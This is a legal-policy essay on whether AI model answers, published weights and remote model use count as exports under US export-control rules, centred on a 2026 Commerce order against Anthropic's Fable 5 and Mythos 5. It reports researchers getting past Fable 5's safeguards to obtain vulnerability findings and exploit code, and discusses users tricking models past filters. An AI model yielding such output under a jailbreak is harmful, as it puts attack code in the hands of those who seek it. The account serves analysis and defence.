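The comparison to a magazine is flawed because a magazine's subscribers all receive the same text, while a model generates each reply for one person, and the next person to ask may get something different. Just Security describes the reply as individualized content for a specific recipient, which seems right. Similarly, an engineering consultancy does not publish its advice just by accepting any client.

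If the user posts the answer on an open website, section 734.7 of the EAR, on its wording, treats the text as published from then on, because it does not require permission first. So a model that later gives the same method to someone else is repeating public information. The posting does not undo the original transfer, which happened while the text was unpublished.

Posting is riskier under the ITAR. An ordinary website may not be one of the eight channels, and the State Department said in 2015 that anyone publishing technical data must get authorization first. *Stagg* does not settle that point, because the firm wanted to republish data that was already public. Under the court's reading, a method printed in a book that libraries stocked would be in the public domain, even if the publisher had broken the rules by printing it.

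### Models with published weights

The exclusion for published information can also apply to a model itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026) suggests that section 734.7 gives Anthropic a "plausible out" from the June 2026 order, because the section exempts widely disseminated software. This looks like a weak defense for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because Anthropic's customers never had the weights to pass on. They received only answers, many of which the exclusion protects better than it protects the models.

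The exclusion for published technology fits much better when a developer posts the weights for anyone to download. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* (2025), a law firm's alert, explains that the January 2025 rule on model weights covered those from training runs of at least 10^26 arithmetic operations but left out published weights, because published technology and software are not subject to the EAR. The rule also left out models trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model, so a large enough published model would have raised the threshold for everyone. A model derived from published weights was exempt too, unless its maker had added training of more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or more than 25 percent of the operations used to train the most advanced published model, whichever was higher.

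BIS has since deleted that entry, but the exclusion in section 734.7 never depended on it. The section's wording leaves some doubt about weights published under a license with conditions. A license that forbids passing the file on probably restricts "further dissemination", while one that only forbids certain uses probably does not. If a company retrains published weights and keeps the new version to itself, that version is unpublished.

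Publishing a model's weights does not publish every answer the model could give, just as printing a set of axioms does not print all the theorems that follow from them. The weights are a file of numbers, and nobody can learn the blade method by reading them. To get the method, someone has to run the model and ask it the right question.

When a user does this on her own machine, it is hard to find an export. If an engineer in Brazil downloads published weights and runs them there, the answer never crosses a border and nobody releases it to her. The developer takes no part in the conversation and may not know it took place. The EAR cover some foreign-made items that are the "direct product" of specified US technology or software, but published weights are no longer subject to the EAR, so it is doubtful that the answer would be covered on that basis.

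The answer can still become an export later. If the engineer in Ohio generates the method on a laptop and emails it to Brazil, she has sent unpublished technology abroad, just as if she had written it herself. If a US cloud company runs the published weights for foreign customers, the answers leave a US server, so the company is in much the same position as a provider with a private model.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can still work only at "the right chokepoints". The rules described so far suggest three possible chokepoints. Before publication, one company holds the weights, and BIS can send it an is-informed letter. Controls on chips can still work after publication, because people need hardware to train and run models. The third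 possibility is companies that host models for others.

BIS could also try to keep published weights under the EAR by adding an exception to section 734.7, as it did for encryption software and firearm files. That would give it a legal claim over the weights but wouldn't remove the copies people already have. Another Just Security article objects that export controls on future models would force developers to check who their users are, "destroying the core of open access".

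US export controls are even harder to apply to foreign open models. Tech Policy Press reported in August 2026 that some US officials had suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, in retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. Export controls are poorly suited to that purpose because a Chinese company that trains a model in China and posts the weights there has exported nothing from the United States. Preventing Americans from using such a model would require a different legal power.

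## Who is the exporter when a model answers a foreign user?

Suppose a foreign engineer asks an American model for the turbine-blade method, and the model gives a complete and correct answer. Suppose also that the answer contains controlled technology and no exclusion applies. If the transfer needed a license, someone should have applied for one before the text reached her. That could have been the developer that trained the model, the cloud company whose chips ran it, the business whose app she used, or the engineer herself.

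### Four candidates

Under the EAR, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms*, an exporter must be located in the US and have the power to "determine and control" what goes abroad. That power has to be the power of a "principal party in interest", meaning someone who gains most from the deal, whether or not the gain is financial.

An engineer in Brazil cannot be the exporter, because she is not in the United States. A Brazilian citizen working in Ohio, however, may need authorization herself. Section 734.15 of the EAR requires it for "any act causing the release" of technology "to yourself or another person", and typing the question is arguably such an act. The rule more naturally fits someone who uses a password to open a controlled file, but its wording also covers releases caused in other ways.

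The cloud company has the best defense. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) concluded in an advisory opinion, a letter that answers an exporter's questions about the rules, that renting out computing power is not subject to the EAR because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. The provider therefore does not have to ask about customers' nationality. BIS relied on a description of a service whose operator could not see what its customers were running. That description fits a cloud company that rents chips to an AI developer, but a cloud company that chooses a model, runs it and sells the answers is in much the same position as a developer.

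A business that builds on someone else's model can also become the exporter. Suppose a software company in Texas sells a design assistant to manufacturers in Brazil and passes their questions to a developer's model. The developer exports nothing when it returns an answer to the Texas company's server in the United States, because both companies are American. The Texas company then sends the answer to Brazil. It is the natural exporter because it chose the customer and controls that transmission. If the software company were in Brazil, the developer would be the likely exporter, because it would be sending the answer out of the country.

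### Does the developer "determine and control" the answer?

The Just Security article says "the most defensible analysis" is to treat the developer as the exporter when the developer also runs the model. Although the developer's control is imperfect, no one else in the United States has more. The developer decides which countries to serve, how to screen users and what safeguards to install.

The developer can reply that it never decided to send a blade design to anyone. An ordinary exporter chooses which drawing to send, but here the engineer chose the subject, the program generated the text, and no employee of the developer saw it. The developer could add that the engineer received the main benefit, a working production method, while the developer received a few cents or a small share of a subscription.

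BIS's 2009 opinion gives this reply some support. BIS reasoned that when a foreign customer exports data it stored or produced on rented computers, the customer receives the main benefit, so the provider is not the exporter. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2013) summarized the position as the provider supplying only a service. But in those cases the technology came from the customer's own files and programs. The reasoning fits well if the engineer uploads her own drawing and asks the model to convert its measurements to inches, and badly if she only asks a question and the model supplies the method.

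BIS returned to the subject in its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), which concerned foreign customers who use a program on an American server without downloading it. It found no export of software but added that "there may be export of technology". It also described the foreign user as causing the processed data to come back. A developer could quote that description in its defense, though BIS did not decide who would be responsible for any technology in the data.

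The developer's defense apparently leaves no one as the exporter. Under the 2009 reasoning, the foreign user is the principal party in interest but cannot be the exporter, and the provider is not the exporter either. That may be tolerable for a customer's own data, but if the reasoning applied to model answers, almost every export to a user abroad would have no responsible party. The Commerce Department revised the definition of exporter in 2000 to prevent such gaps. It wanted "some party to the transaction" to be clearly responsible for licensing, according to the rule published by GovInfo. BIS would probably reject the defense for that reason.

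The ITAR do not define "exporter", but the State Department gave a partial answer in its final rule *International Traffic in Arms* (2016). It wrote that when a foreign person actually gains access to technical data, whoever made that access possible "is an exporter" with respect to that release. The word "an" leaves room for several exporters. The department was presumably thinking of existing documents, whereas a model generates an answer only when someone asks for it. Even so, a company that sells foreign customers access to a model would find it hard to argue that it had not provided access to the answers.

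### Strict liability and penalties

If the developer is the exporter, it can face a civil penalty even if it did not know what the model answered. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the government does not have to prove knowledge or carelessness. But strict liability applies only to someone who has made an unauthorized export or broken some other rule, so it does not settle whether the developer or someone else was the exporter.

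Fault still affects the outcome. The State Department wrote in 2016 that it would consider all the circumstances of an unauthorized release and assess responsibility by the "relative culpability" of everyone involved. A developer that broke the rules despite serious safeguards might therefore pay little or no penalty.

Criminal liability requires a willful violation under both the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the EAR, and the Arms Export Control Act, the statute behind the ITAR. Courts generally require proof that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, which is a higher standard than "knowledge" in the EAR. A developer that did not know its model was explaining turbine blades has not committed a crime.

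Both statutes set the criminal maximum at $1 million per violation and, for individuals, 20 years in prison. The civil maximums rise with inflation, and after the January 2025 adjustments they were $374,474 per violation under the EAR and $1,271,078 under the ITAR, or twice the value of the transaction if that was more. Since a single answer may cost a few cents, the fixed sums would normally apply. Each is small beside an AI company's revenue, but a model can give controlled answers to thousands of people, and each transfer could be a separate violation. Both agencies can also bar a violator from exporting, which might be the worse punishment for a company with customers worldwide.

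A user may trick a model into giving an answer that its safeguards should have blocked. According to Just Security, this would not automatically excuse the developer under strict liability, because the export still took place. The trick does make a willful violation by the developer much harder to prove, and it shifts culpability toward the user. But if the developer learns that a trick works reliably and doesn't fix the problem for months, it is aware of a high probability of further releases and can no longer present itself as a victim.

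### One answer, four recipients

Suppose the model runs on a server in Virginia and gives the same complete blade method to four people. The EAR column below assumes a commercial engine blade that exceeds the listed endurance, and the ITAR column assumes a blade for a listed military engine.

| Recipient | Legal event | Likely exporter | License under the EAR? | Authorization under the ITAR? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
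| Canadian in Canada | Export to Canada | Developer | No | Yes, unless an exemption applies |
| South African national in the United States | Deemed export to South Africa | Developer | Yes | Yes |
| Russian in Russia | Export to Russia | Developer | Yes; refusal likely | Yes; refusal likely |
| US citizen in the United States, who forwards it abroad | No export until the forwarding | The citizen | Depends on the destination | Yes, unless an exemption applies |

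In the first row, if the reader in Toronto is an Iranian citizen on a student visa, the transmission is an export to Canada, and the release to her is a "deemed reexport" to Iran. The developer would have to know both her location and her citizenship. If the South African had a green card, no license would be needed.

The last row applies only if the US citizen is in the United States. If he reads the answer in a hotel in São Paulo, the text has already left the country, which makes it an export even though he is an American. If he reads it at home and then emails it to a supplier in Brazil, he becomes the exporter. He is strictly liable too, although he may not know that a few paragraphs about casting metal could need a license. In that case the developer has exported nothing, and would normally be at risk only if it helped him while knowing of his plan.

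### Foreign staff inside AI laboratories

AI companies employ many foreign nationals, who often use internal versions of models before the public release. Just Security points out that these versions may be more capable than the public ones and may lack their safeguards. If a foreign engineer at a laboratory in California gets the blade method from an internal model, the laboratory may have made a deemed export.

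A release happens when an answer reveals controlled technology to that engineer, not when she is given an account. The State Department confirmed in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technical data is not a release, and *Get Ready Here They Come*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, describes the same position under the EAR. The June 2026 order went further by cutting off Anthropic's foreign employees from two models regardless of what they asked, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

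Foreign staff who review users' conversations create a separate risk. In 2011, BIS considered foreign network administrators at a cloud company who might see customers' controlled files. It concluded that the company was not an "exporter" and so would not be making a deemed export. Export Law Blog objected that anyone who gives a foreign national access to controlled technology is a deemed exporter, whether or not they are an exporter in the ordinary sense. The objection has force because the deemed export rule concerns the release itself. Even if BIS was right, its opinion covered technology that customers had generated, so an AI company could not comfortably rely on it if a foreign safety reviewer read a blade method written by the company's own model.

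Companies usually manage these risks with a technology control plan, which sets out in writing who may see controlled information and how the company will check compliance. Universities, national laboratories and defense contractors already use such plans. For an AI laboratory, Just Security recommends comprehensively logging internal conversations, screening personnel, limiting digital and physical access, training staff, and conducting regular audits.

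Logging matters more in an AI laboratory than in an ordinary factory because the laboratory may learn that an answer was controlled only by reading it afterward, whereas a factory can lock up a drawing it already knows is controlled. The laboratory can screen employees to identify which are foreign persons and which countries count for each of them. Under the ITAR, these include countries whose citizenship an employee has renounced, but not a country where the employee was merely born. The laboratory can then restrict its riskiest work, such as testing a model without safeguards on weapons questions, to people who need no license or already have one. These measures do not prevent a model from unexpectedly giving a controlled answer to an ordinary question, but they limit how many people are likely to see it and give the laboratory a record to show investigators. Friling Law lists inadequate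 technology control plans among the recurring problems in ITAR enforcement.

### Can a model's help be a "defense service"?

The ITAR regulate defense services as well as transfers of controlled information. According to eCFR's *Defense service*, these services include "the furnishing of assistance (including training)" to foreign persons in activities such as designing, making, repairing or using a defense article. Performing such a service for a foreign person is itself an export under *22 C.F.R. § 120.50*.

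This route could bypass the public-information defense. The ITAR's section 124.1, reproduced by Lexaris, requires approval for defense services even if they involve no technical data and rely only on public-domain information. For example, an American consultant who uses only library books to help a foreign air force repair a fighter engine needs approval. If a model's help counts in the same way, a paraphrase of the handbook chapter on turbine blades could be a defense service even though it contains no technical data, and so could the vague troubleshooting advice about cracked castings.

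The rule is easy to apply when a person uses a model as a tool. CSET gives the example of an American who uses an AI system to help a foreigner develop a better weapon. The American furnishes the assistance, and using software does not change that. The rule is harder to apply when the foreigner asks the model directly and no American takes part.

The definition's wording gives some support for treating the provider as the one furnishing assistance. Companies furnish assistance through products as well as employees, and the definition does not require a human to compose the advice. Its paragraph on military training includes instruction through "publications and media of all kinds". A company that sold a foreign navy a model adapted for maintaining the navy's American-made missiles would find it very hard to argue that only the software, and not the company, was furnishing assistance.

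For a general-purpose model and an anonymous user, this reading is too broad. The definition does not require the provider to know what the user is working on. If automated answers count regardless of knowledge, the provider furnishes a defense service whenever a foreign mechanic asks about a bolt on a military truck, and a search engine that finds him the right manual would seem to do the same. "Assistance" more naturally describes help that someone directs at a particular foreign person's project. On that narrower reading, a contract with a foreign weapons maker, or a company engineer who adapts the model to its work, would probably make the provider's help a defense service, but offering the model on an open website would not.

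The State Department has not adopted a definition that resolves this question. Its proposed revision (State Department 2024) would have changed the wording to "assistance, including training or consulting", according to the National Law Review. A model appears to be consulting when it troubleshoots a design over many replies, but the definition in force in June 2026 did not include the word "consulting".

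### Support by US persons

The EAR have a comparable rule, section 744.6, for a shorter list of dangerous activities. eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* requires a US person, including a company, to get a license to "support" chemical or biological weapons anywhere, nuclear explosives or missiles in many countries, and certain factories that make ingredients for chemical weapons. The rule also covers support for military-intelligence organizations and activities in several countries, including China and Russia. Support includes "any contract, service, or employment you know may assist or benefit" any of these activities or organizations.

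BIS applied this rule to an automated service in 2009, in the same opinion that put computing power outside the EAR's ordinary controls. It concluded that a cloud provider was performing a service and would need a license if it knew the service would help with the listed weapons activities. By that reasoning, a model's answers are part of the service the provider supplies under its contract with the customer, so nobody has to decide whether a model can "assist" in a human sense. The rule has since expanded from services that the provider knows will "directly assist" the weapons work to those it knows "may assist or benefit" it.

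Section 744.6 excludes published material and fundamental research only from its restrictions on advanced chip manufacturing, not from those on weapons activities. A provider could therefore break the rule by continuing to serve a known foreign missile program, even if every answer came from published sources.

The word "know" keeps this from covering every chatbot. A provider whose anonymous user asks about metal fatigue knows nothing relevant. If an employee reads a conversation that plainly concerns a biological weapon and leaves the account open, the provider knows enough. Turning off monitoring to avoid such discoveries would be a poor defense, since BIS infers knowledge from willful avoidance. A conversation that an automated filter has flagged but no employee has read falls between these cases. BIS could argue that the flag made the provider aware of a high probability that the conversation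 concerned a weapon, but the argument would be weak if most of the filter's flags were false alarms.

BIS can remove the doubt by notifying a company in an "is informed" letter that its activity "could involve" prohibited support. The company then needs a license. BIS refuses applications where the support would materially contribute to the listed weapons activities, so in a serious case the requirement effectively bans the activity.

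Ordinary foreign armed forces mostly fall outside section 744.6. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed extending the section to support for certain foreign military users and military production, but the text in force in August 2026 did not include that expansion. A provider that knowingly helps such a force plan its food deliveries is therefore unlikely to need a license under this section. If the same customer asks for help repairing its missiles, the ITAR's rule on defense services becomes the main concern.

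## Is using a model over the internet an export?

In the turbine-blade example, the controlled item is the blade, so a foreigner can ask the model for a pancake recipe without raising an export problem. In June 2026, the Commerce Department treated the model itself as the controlled item. It required Anthropic to get a license before exporting either of two models, and Anthropic interpreted this as covering any use of them by a foreign national, whatever the request. The order ended after eighteen days, before any court had ruled on it, so whether remote use of a model counts as an export remains unsettled.

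### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. The two products share one underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, particularly for cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, soon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to the government.

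On June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, the fullest account of the letter's terms, Anthropic needed a license to send either model out of the United States, send it from one foreign country to another, transfer it within a foreign country, or release it to a foreign person inside the United States. The requirement would last until BIS sent another letter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says Lutnick gave no specific details of the security concern.

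The order left Americans in the United States free to use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time and disabled both models for everyone within hours. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that was testing the models, also lost access. Anthropic's other models stayed online.

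The two sides described the danger very differently. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Two days after the letter, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

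Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. When it later gave the same material to other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models and described the task, whereas the government published no technical evidence. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. The public evidence favors Anthropic's view of how dangerous the demonstrated behavior was. Officials may have been more worried that someone would use a similar technique to get more harmful output from the model, and the tests don't rule that out.

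On June 18 two Democratic and two Republican members of the House wrote to Lutnick asking for the order's legal and factual basis. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued the government in federal court in Washington. Its product depended on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers were Canadians working in Canada. Legion asked the court to set the order aside, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority. Anthropic did not join the suit.

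Lutnick relaxed the order on June 26 in a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He removed the license requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 US companies, agencies and other institutions, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The restrictions on Fable 5 did not change, although it had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5. It had far more users, though, and nobody had vetted them.

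On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised government evaluators expanded early access to future models. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as basing the withdrawal on BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. A withdrawal based on risk does not give up any of the legal power that BIS had claimed.

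Legion dropped its suit after access returned, so the court never ruled. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026).

At a House hearing in July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, defended the order, saying that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see what evaluation supported the order,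 unless those tests came after the order or officials had evidence they did not disclose.

Kessler also told the committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but BIS can send an is-informed letter without their formal approval.

### The two legal authorities

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two sources of authority Lutnick cited. The first, a section of the Export Control Reform Act (50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)), lets the department establish interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The second, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a license for any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk of its diversion to a "military-intelligence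 end use" or "end user" in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The statute suits the subject matter. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, and it would be hard to argue that such a model is not an emerging technology with security importance. The objection is procedural. The four House members asked in their June 18 letter (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026) whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that, as they read it, section 4817 requires before it identifies a technology as emerging.

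Kessler's testimony only partly answers the members' questions. He explained why an is-informed letter needs no approval from other departments, which is a good answer for section 744.22. But the members were asking how a technology comes under section 4817, and if the statute requires certain steps for that, BIS can't skip them by choosing a quicker form of notice. The government could reply that interim controls would be of little use if they had to wait for public comments.

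Section 744.22 does expressly provide for is-informed letters, but it concerns military intelligence in particular countries, and the order applied to foreign persons everywhere, including Legion's Canadian developers. Harvard Law Review calls the choice of section odd and notes that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says that BIS has usually sent such letters about specific counterparties and calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

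A reasonable answer to part of that criticism is that a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to open an account in its own name. It could use a company in a third country or a stolen Canadian login, so if Anthropic can't tell its users apart, every foreign account carries some risk. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give BIS's finding a factual basis, but notes that nobody had used this ground for a worldwide requirement before. Semafor reported a more specific worry, that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company.

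That worry would justify requiring a license for those partners, but it is a much weaker reason to require one for a Canadian engineer employed by Anthropic, whose identity and nationality the company already knew.

BIS also had to treat a model as an item. This is easier to justify, because nearly everything in the United States is subject to the EAR, and a model consists of software and a file of numbers. Still, Mayer Brown believes this would be the first time Commerce had treated a model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but the firm traces that word back to at least 1996, so its drafters can't have been thinking of anything like Fable 5.

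Even if both authorities applied, the order's effect on customers would still depend on what, if anything, Anthropic exports when it answers a foreign user. BIS can use an is-informed letter to require a license for an export, but not to turn some other activity into an export.

### Weights, dangerous outputs or all use

Rozenshtein wrote on June 15, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, and considered three things that the order might control.

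A control on the weights alone is the easiest to defend, because sending the weights abroad looks like an export under any interpretation. It would not affect Anthropic's customers, who never receive them. But it would affect foreign employees who work with the weights, including, as Rozenshtein warns, some of the researchers Anthropic would need to fix a jailbreak.

Inside the United States, the deemed-export rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* covers releases of technology and source code "but not object code". The January 2025 rule had classed weights as technology. Without that classification, a company could argue that weights are more like object code, because a machine runs them and nobody can read them. According to Harvard Law Review, access to the weights is probably a release of technology. That seems right for an engineer who studies and modifies the model,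 but less certain for one who only copies the file to another server.

On Rozenshtein's second reading, the order controls dangerous outputs, such as working attack code. A model's answer can contain controlled technology and plainly reaches the user, so this reading avoids the question of whether a release took place. Mayer Brown also suggests that BIS may have been concerned with the models' offensive outputs and may not have meant to claim jurisdiction over AI models in general.

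As Harvard Law Review observes, however, Lutnick's order imposed a license requirement on the two named models without mentioning individual outputs or identifying any controlled item that those outputs would help someone develop. An output also can't be classified before someone requests it, because it doesn't exist yet.

The remaining reading is that the order covers all use of the models, whatever the user asks for. Anthropic understood it this way, and Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described it as aimed at "the mere usage" of the models. Lutnick's second letter suggests that he agreed. He exempted the foreign employees of approved organizations so that they could use Mythos 5 again. Those employees would send prompts and read answers without receiving the weights, so they would have needed an exemption only if Commerce regarded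 remote use as an export or release of the model.

The June 12 letter is less clear. According to Harvard Law Review, its operative words are "sending or taking" the model and "release of the model". If remote use involves neither, the letter, read literally, never prohibited it. Anthropic could in theory have kept serving foreign customers and defended that reading later, but it would have faced civil and possibly criminal penalties if it was wrong. Very few companies would take that risk over a definition that no court had interpreted.

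### What a remote user receives

Under the EAR, an export to a user abroad, such as the Brazilian supplier, requires an "actual shipment or transmission" of an item out of the country. An export to a foreign user in the United States, such as the Brazilian colleague in Ohio, requires a release of technology or source code. Remote use of a model doesn't easily meet either definition.

When the supplier sends a prompt, the server sends an answer to Brazil, but the model's weights, architecture and source code stay in Virginia. The answer may itself be controlled technology and so may need a license, but the model is not exported. Similarly, when a foreign aircraft maker pays to test a wing in an American wind tunnel, the tunnel is not exported, although the test results may be controlled and emailing them abroad may require a license.

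A release to the colleague in Ohio requires either an inspection that "reveals" technology or source code, or an oral or written exchange of it. Someone who chats with Fable 5 sees its answers but doesn't learn how Anthropic built it. In its 2016 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that "theoretical or potential access" is not a release because it reveals nothing, and that merely seeing equipment does not necessarily let a person glean technology from it.

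Critics of the order perhaps overemphasize the phrase about potential access, since a customer who uses a model every day has actual access to something. The 2016 rule's requirement that access reveal the technology is more useful here, because a person can operate a machine for years without learning how to make one.

BIS confirmed in the same document that the EAR, unlike the ITAR, do not control services as such. It gave two exceptions, the restrictions on US persons supporting weapons work and on servicing an item in connection with a violation of the rules. Selling answers from a model on the seller's own server looks like a service, and neither exception would cover an ordinary use such as helping a foreign student with algebra.

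The three advisory opinions on cloud computing support the same conclusion. In 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security put rented computing power outside the Export Administration Regulations, but added that manuals or consulting services that teach a customer how to use the system could still be subject to the regulations unless they were public. Burns (2011) pointed out that the problem underlying the 2011 opinion on foreign network administrators extends to the whole internet, since traffic between two Americans may pass through servers whose foreign administrators could read it.

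The 2014 opinion covers the situation closest to remote use of a model. A company had asked about customers who use programs on an American server without downloading them. Some of the programs were encryption software that certain foreign governments could not receive without a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that no software left the country, so those governments could use it on the server without a license. By the same reasoning, a foreign customer who uses Fable 5 on Anthropic's server has not received Fable 5, even if Fable 5 is a controlled item.

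These opinions have limits, since a model supplies new content and BIS left open in 2014 the possibility that technology might be exported. Those limits matter a great deal to whether an answer is controlled, but much less to whether the provider has exported the model, because the program stays where it was in every case. BIS can change its position, but Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on the opinions and that BIS still had all three on its website in June 2026. A court would probably expect BIS to explain the change.

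In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both take the bill as a sign that existing law does not allow this. That inference is fair but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have, and a vote in one chamber in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018.

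### Why the government might still be right

Supporters of the order can argue that governments restrict technical knowledge because of what foreigners might do with it, and that remote use can be enough for that. Reddie writes that what crosses the border is "access to capability rather than possession of technology". A foreign hacker who wants attack code gets the same code whether the model runs on his own computer or on a server in Virginia. It seems strange that BIS could stop Anthropic from sending him the weights but not from selling him access to the model.

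Possession does make a practical difference, however. Anthropic can filter a remote user's requests, watch for patterns of misuse and close the account, but it can do none of this once the user has the model file. So there are good reasons to regulate remote access and possession separately. The wording of the EAR, which refers to shipments, transmissions and releases, also weighs against the argument from purpose. That argument better supports passing the Remote Access Security Act than reading the act's contents into the present rules.

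A more modest defense is that stopping all use prevents some exports that BIS clearly can control. If a model's safeguards fail, the provider can't be sure of withholding the controlled answers while letting the rest through. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, a commentary by the export lawyer Loveless, finds the government's case persuasive on this ground: "you stop the deemed export first and adjudicate the technical merits later." Section 4817's interim controls seem suited to such an emergency.

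This defense requires only that some of a model's answers are exports and that the provider has no adequate way to separate them from the others. As Rozenshtein says, its success depends on whether Anthropic's filters worked, which the parties disputed. Amazon's researchers showed that the filters were imperfect. But Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and if one narrow jailbreak were enough to show that filters are inadequate, BIS could cut off foreign use of every capable model on the market.

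The government would have a much better case if it had shown that the jailbreak opened up a wide range of dangerous help, or help that other models could not give, but Anthropic's tests suggest it did neither. Officials who have just heard about a jailbreak may need a few days to assess it, but the restrictions on Fable 5 lasted eighteen days. The letter was also an awkward instrument, since it required a license to export the model when the aim was to prevent the export of certain answers.

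Commerce could also argue that a model's answers transfer its abilities, because a foreign user who trained a new model on enough of them, a process called distillation, could eventually obtain much of what the weights would have provided. Harvard Law Review expects this argument and compares the answers to object code. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, although the process is slow and difficult. Yet a company that gives object code to a foreign person in the United States has not made a deemed export. Harvard Law Review reasons that a conversation with a model likewise should not count as a release just because distillation is possible.

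The comparison with object code is useful but inexact. BIS expressly excluded object code from the deemed-export rule, but it has not done so for model answers. The exclusion also does not apply abroad, so sending object code to Brazil is still an export. A simpler reply to the distillation argument is that hardly any users are distilling anything. The argument might support restrictions on a customer who sends millions of prompts, but an engineer who asks one question about a casting could not rebuild the model from the answer.

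Under the EAR's current wording, using a model remotely is probably not in itself an export of the model. An individual answer can still be an export of any technology it contains.

The Treasury might have had more power over the service itself. Its sanctions on Russia already cover certain cloud-based services, as Harvard Law Review notes. But the statute behind those sanctions exempts "informational materials", which could include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter. The same essay calls a 2019 executive order on foreign threats to American communications technology a poor fit because its drafters had imports in mind.

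### Where the rules stand

The Commerce Control List no longer has an entry that covers model weights as such. The Bureau of Industry and Security added one, 4E091, in January 2025 but never enforced it, and a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 removed it. A companion rule had extended the entry to weights produced in foreign data centers that used specified advanced chips or computers subject to the EAR. Even if enforced, the entry would have controlled the file containing the weights, not a customer's conversations with the model.

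In the same November rule, BIS addressed remote computing by requiring a license for chips that an exporter knows will go into data centers providing significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing capacity, and says linked data centers count together toward it. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days to get a license or "face future export restrictions". BIS is accepting comments on the rule until January 19, 2027.

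BIS regulated the chips, which let it avoid deciding whether remote access is itself an export. It may have done so because it was more confident of its authority over chips, or because it found hardware easier to police. The condition on chips does not cover a Chinese company that uses an American model on a server in Virginia, because no chips leave the country.

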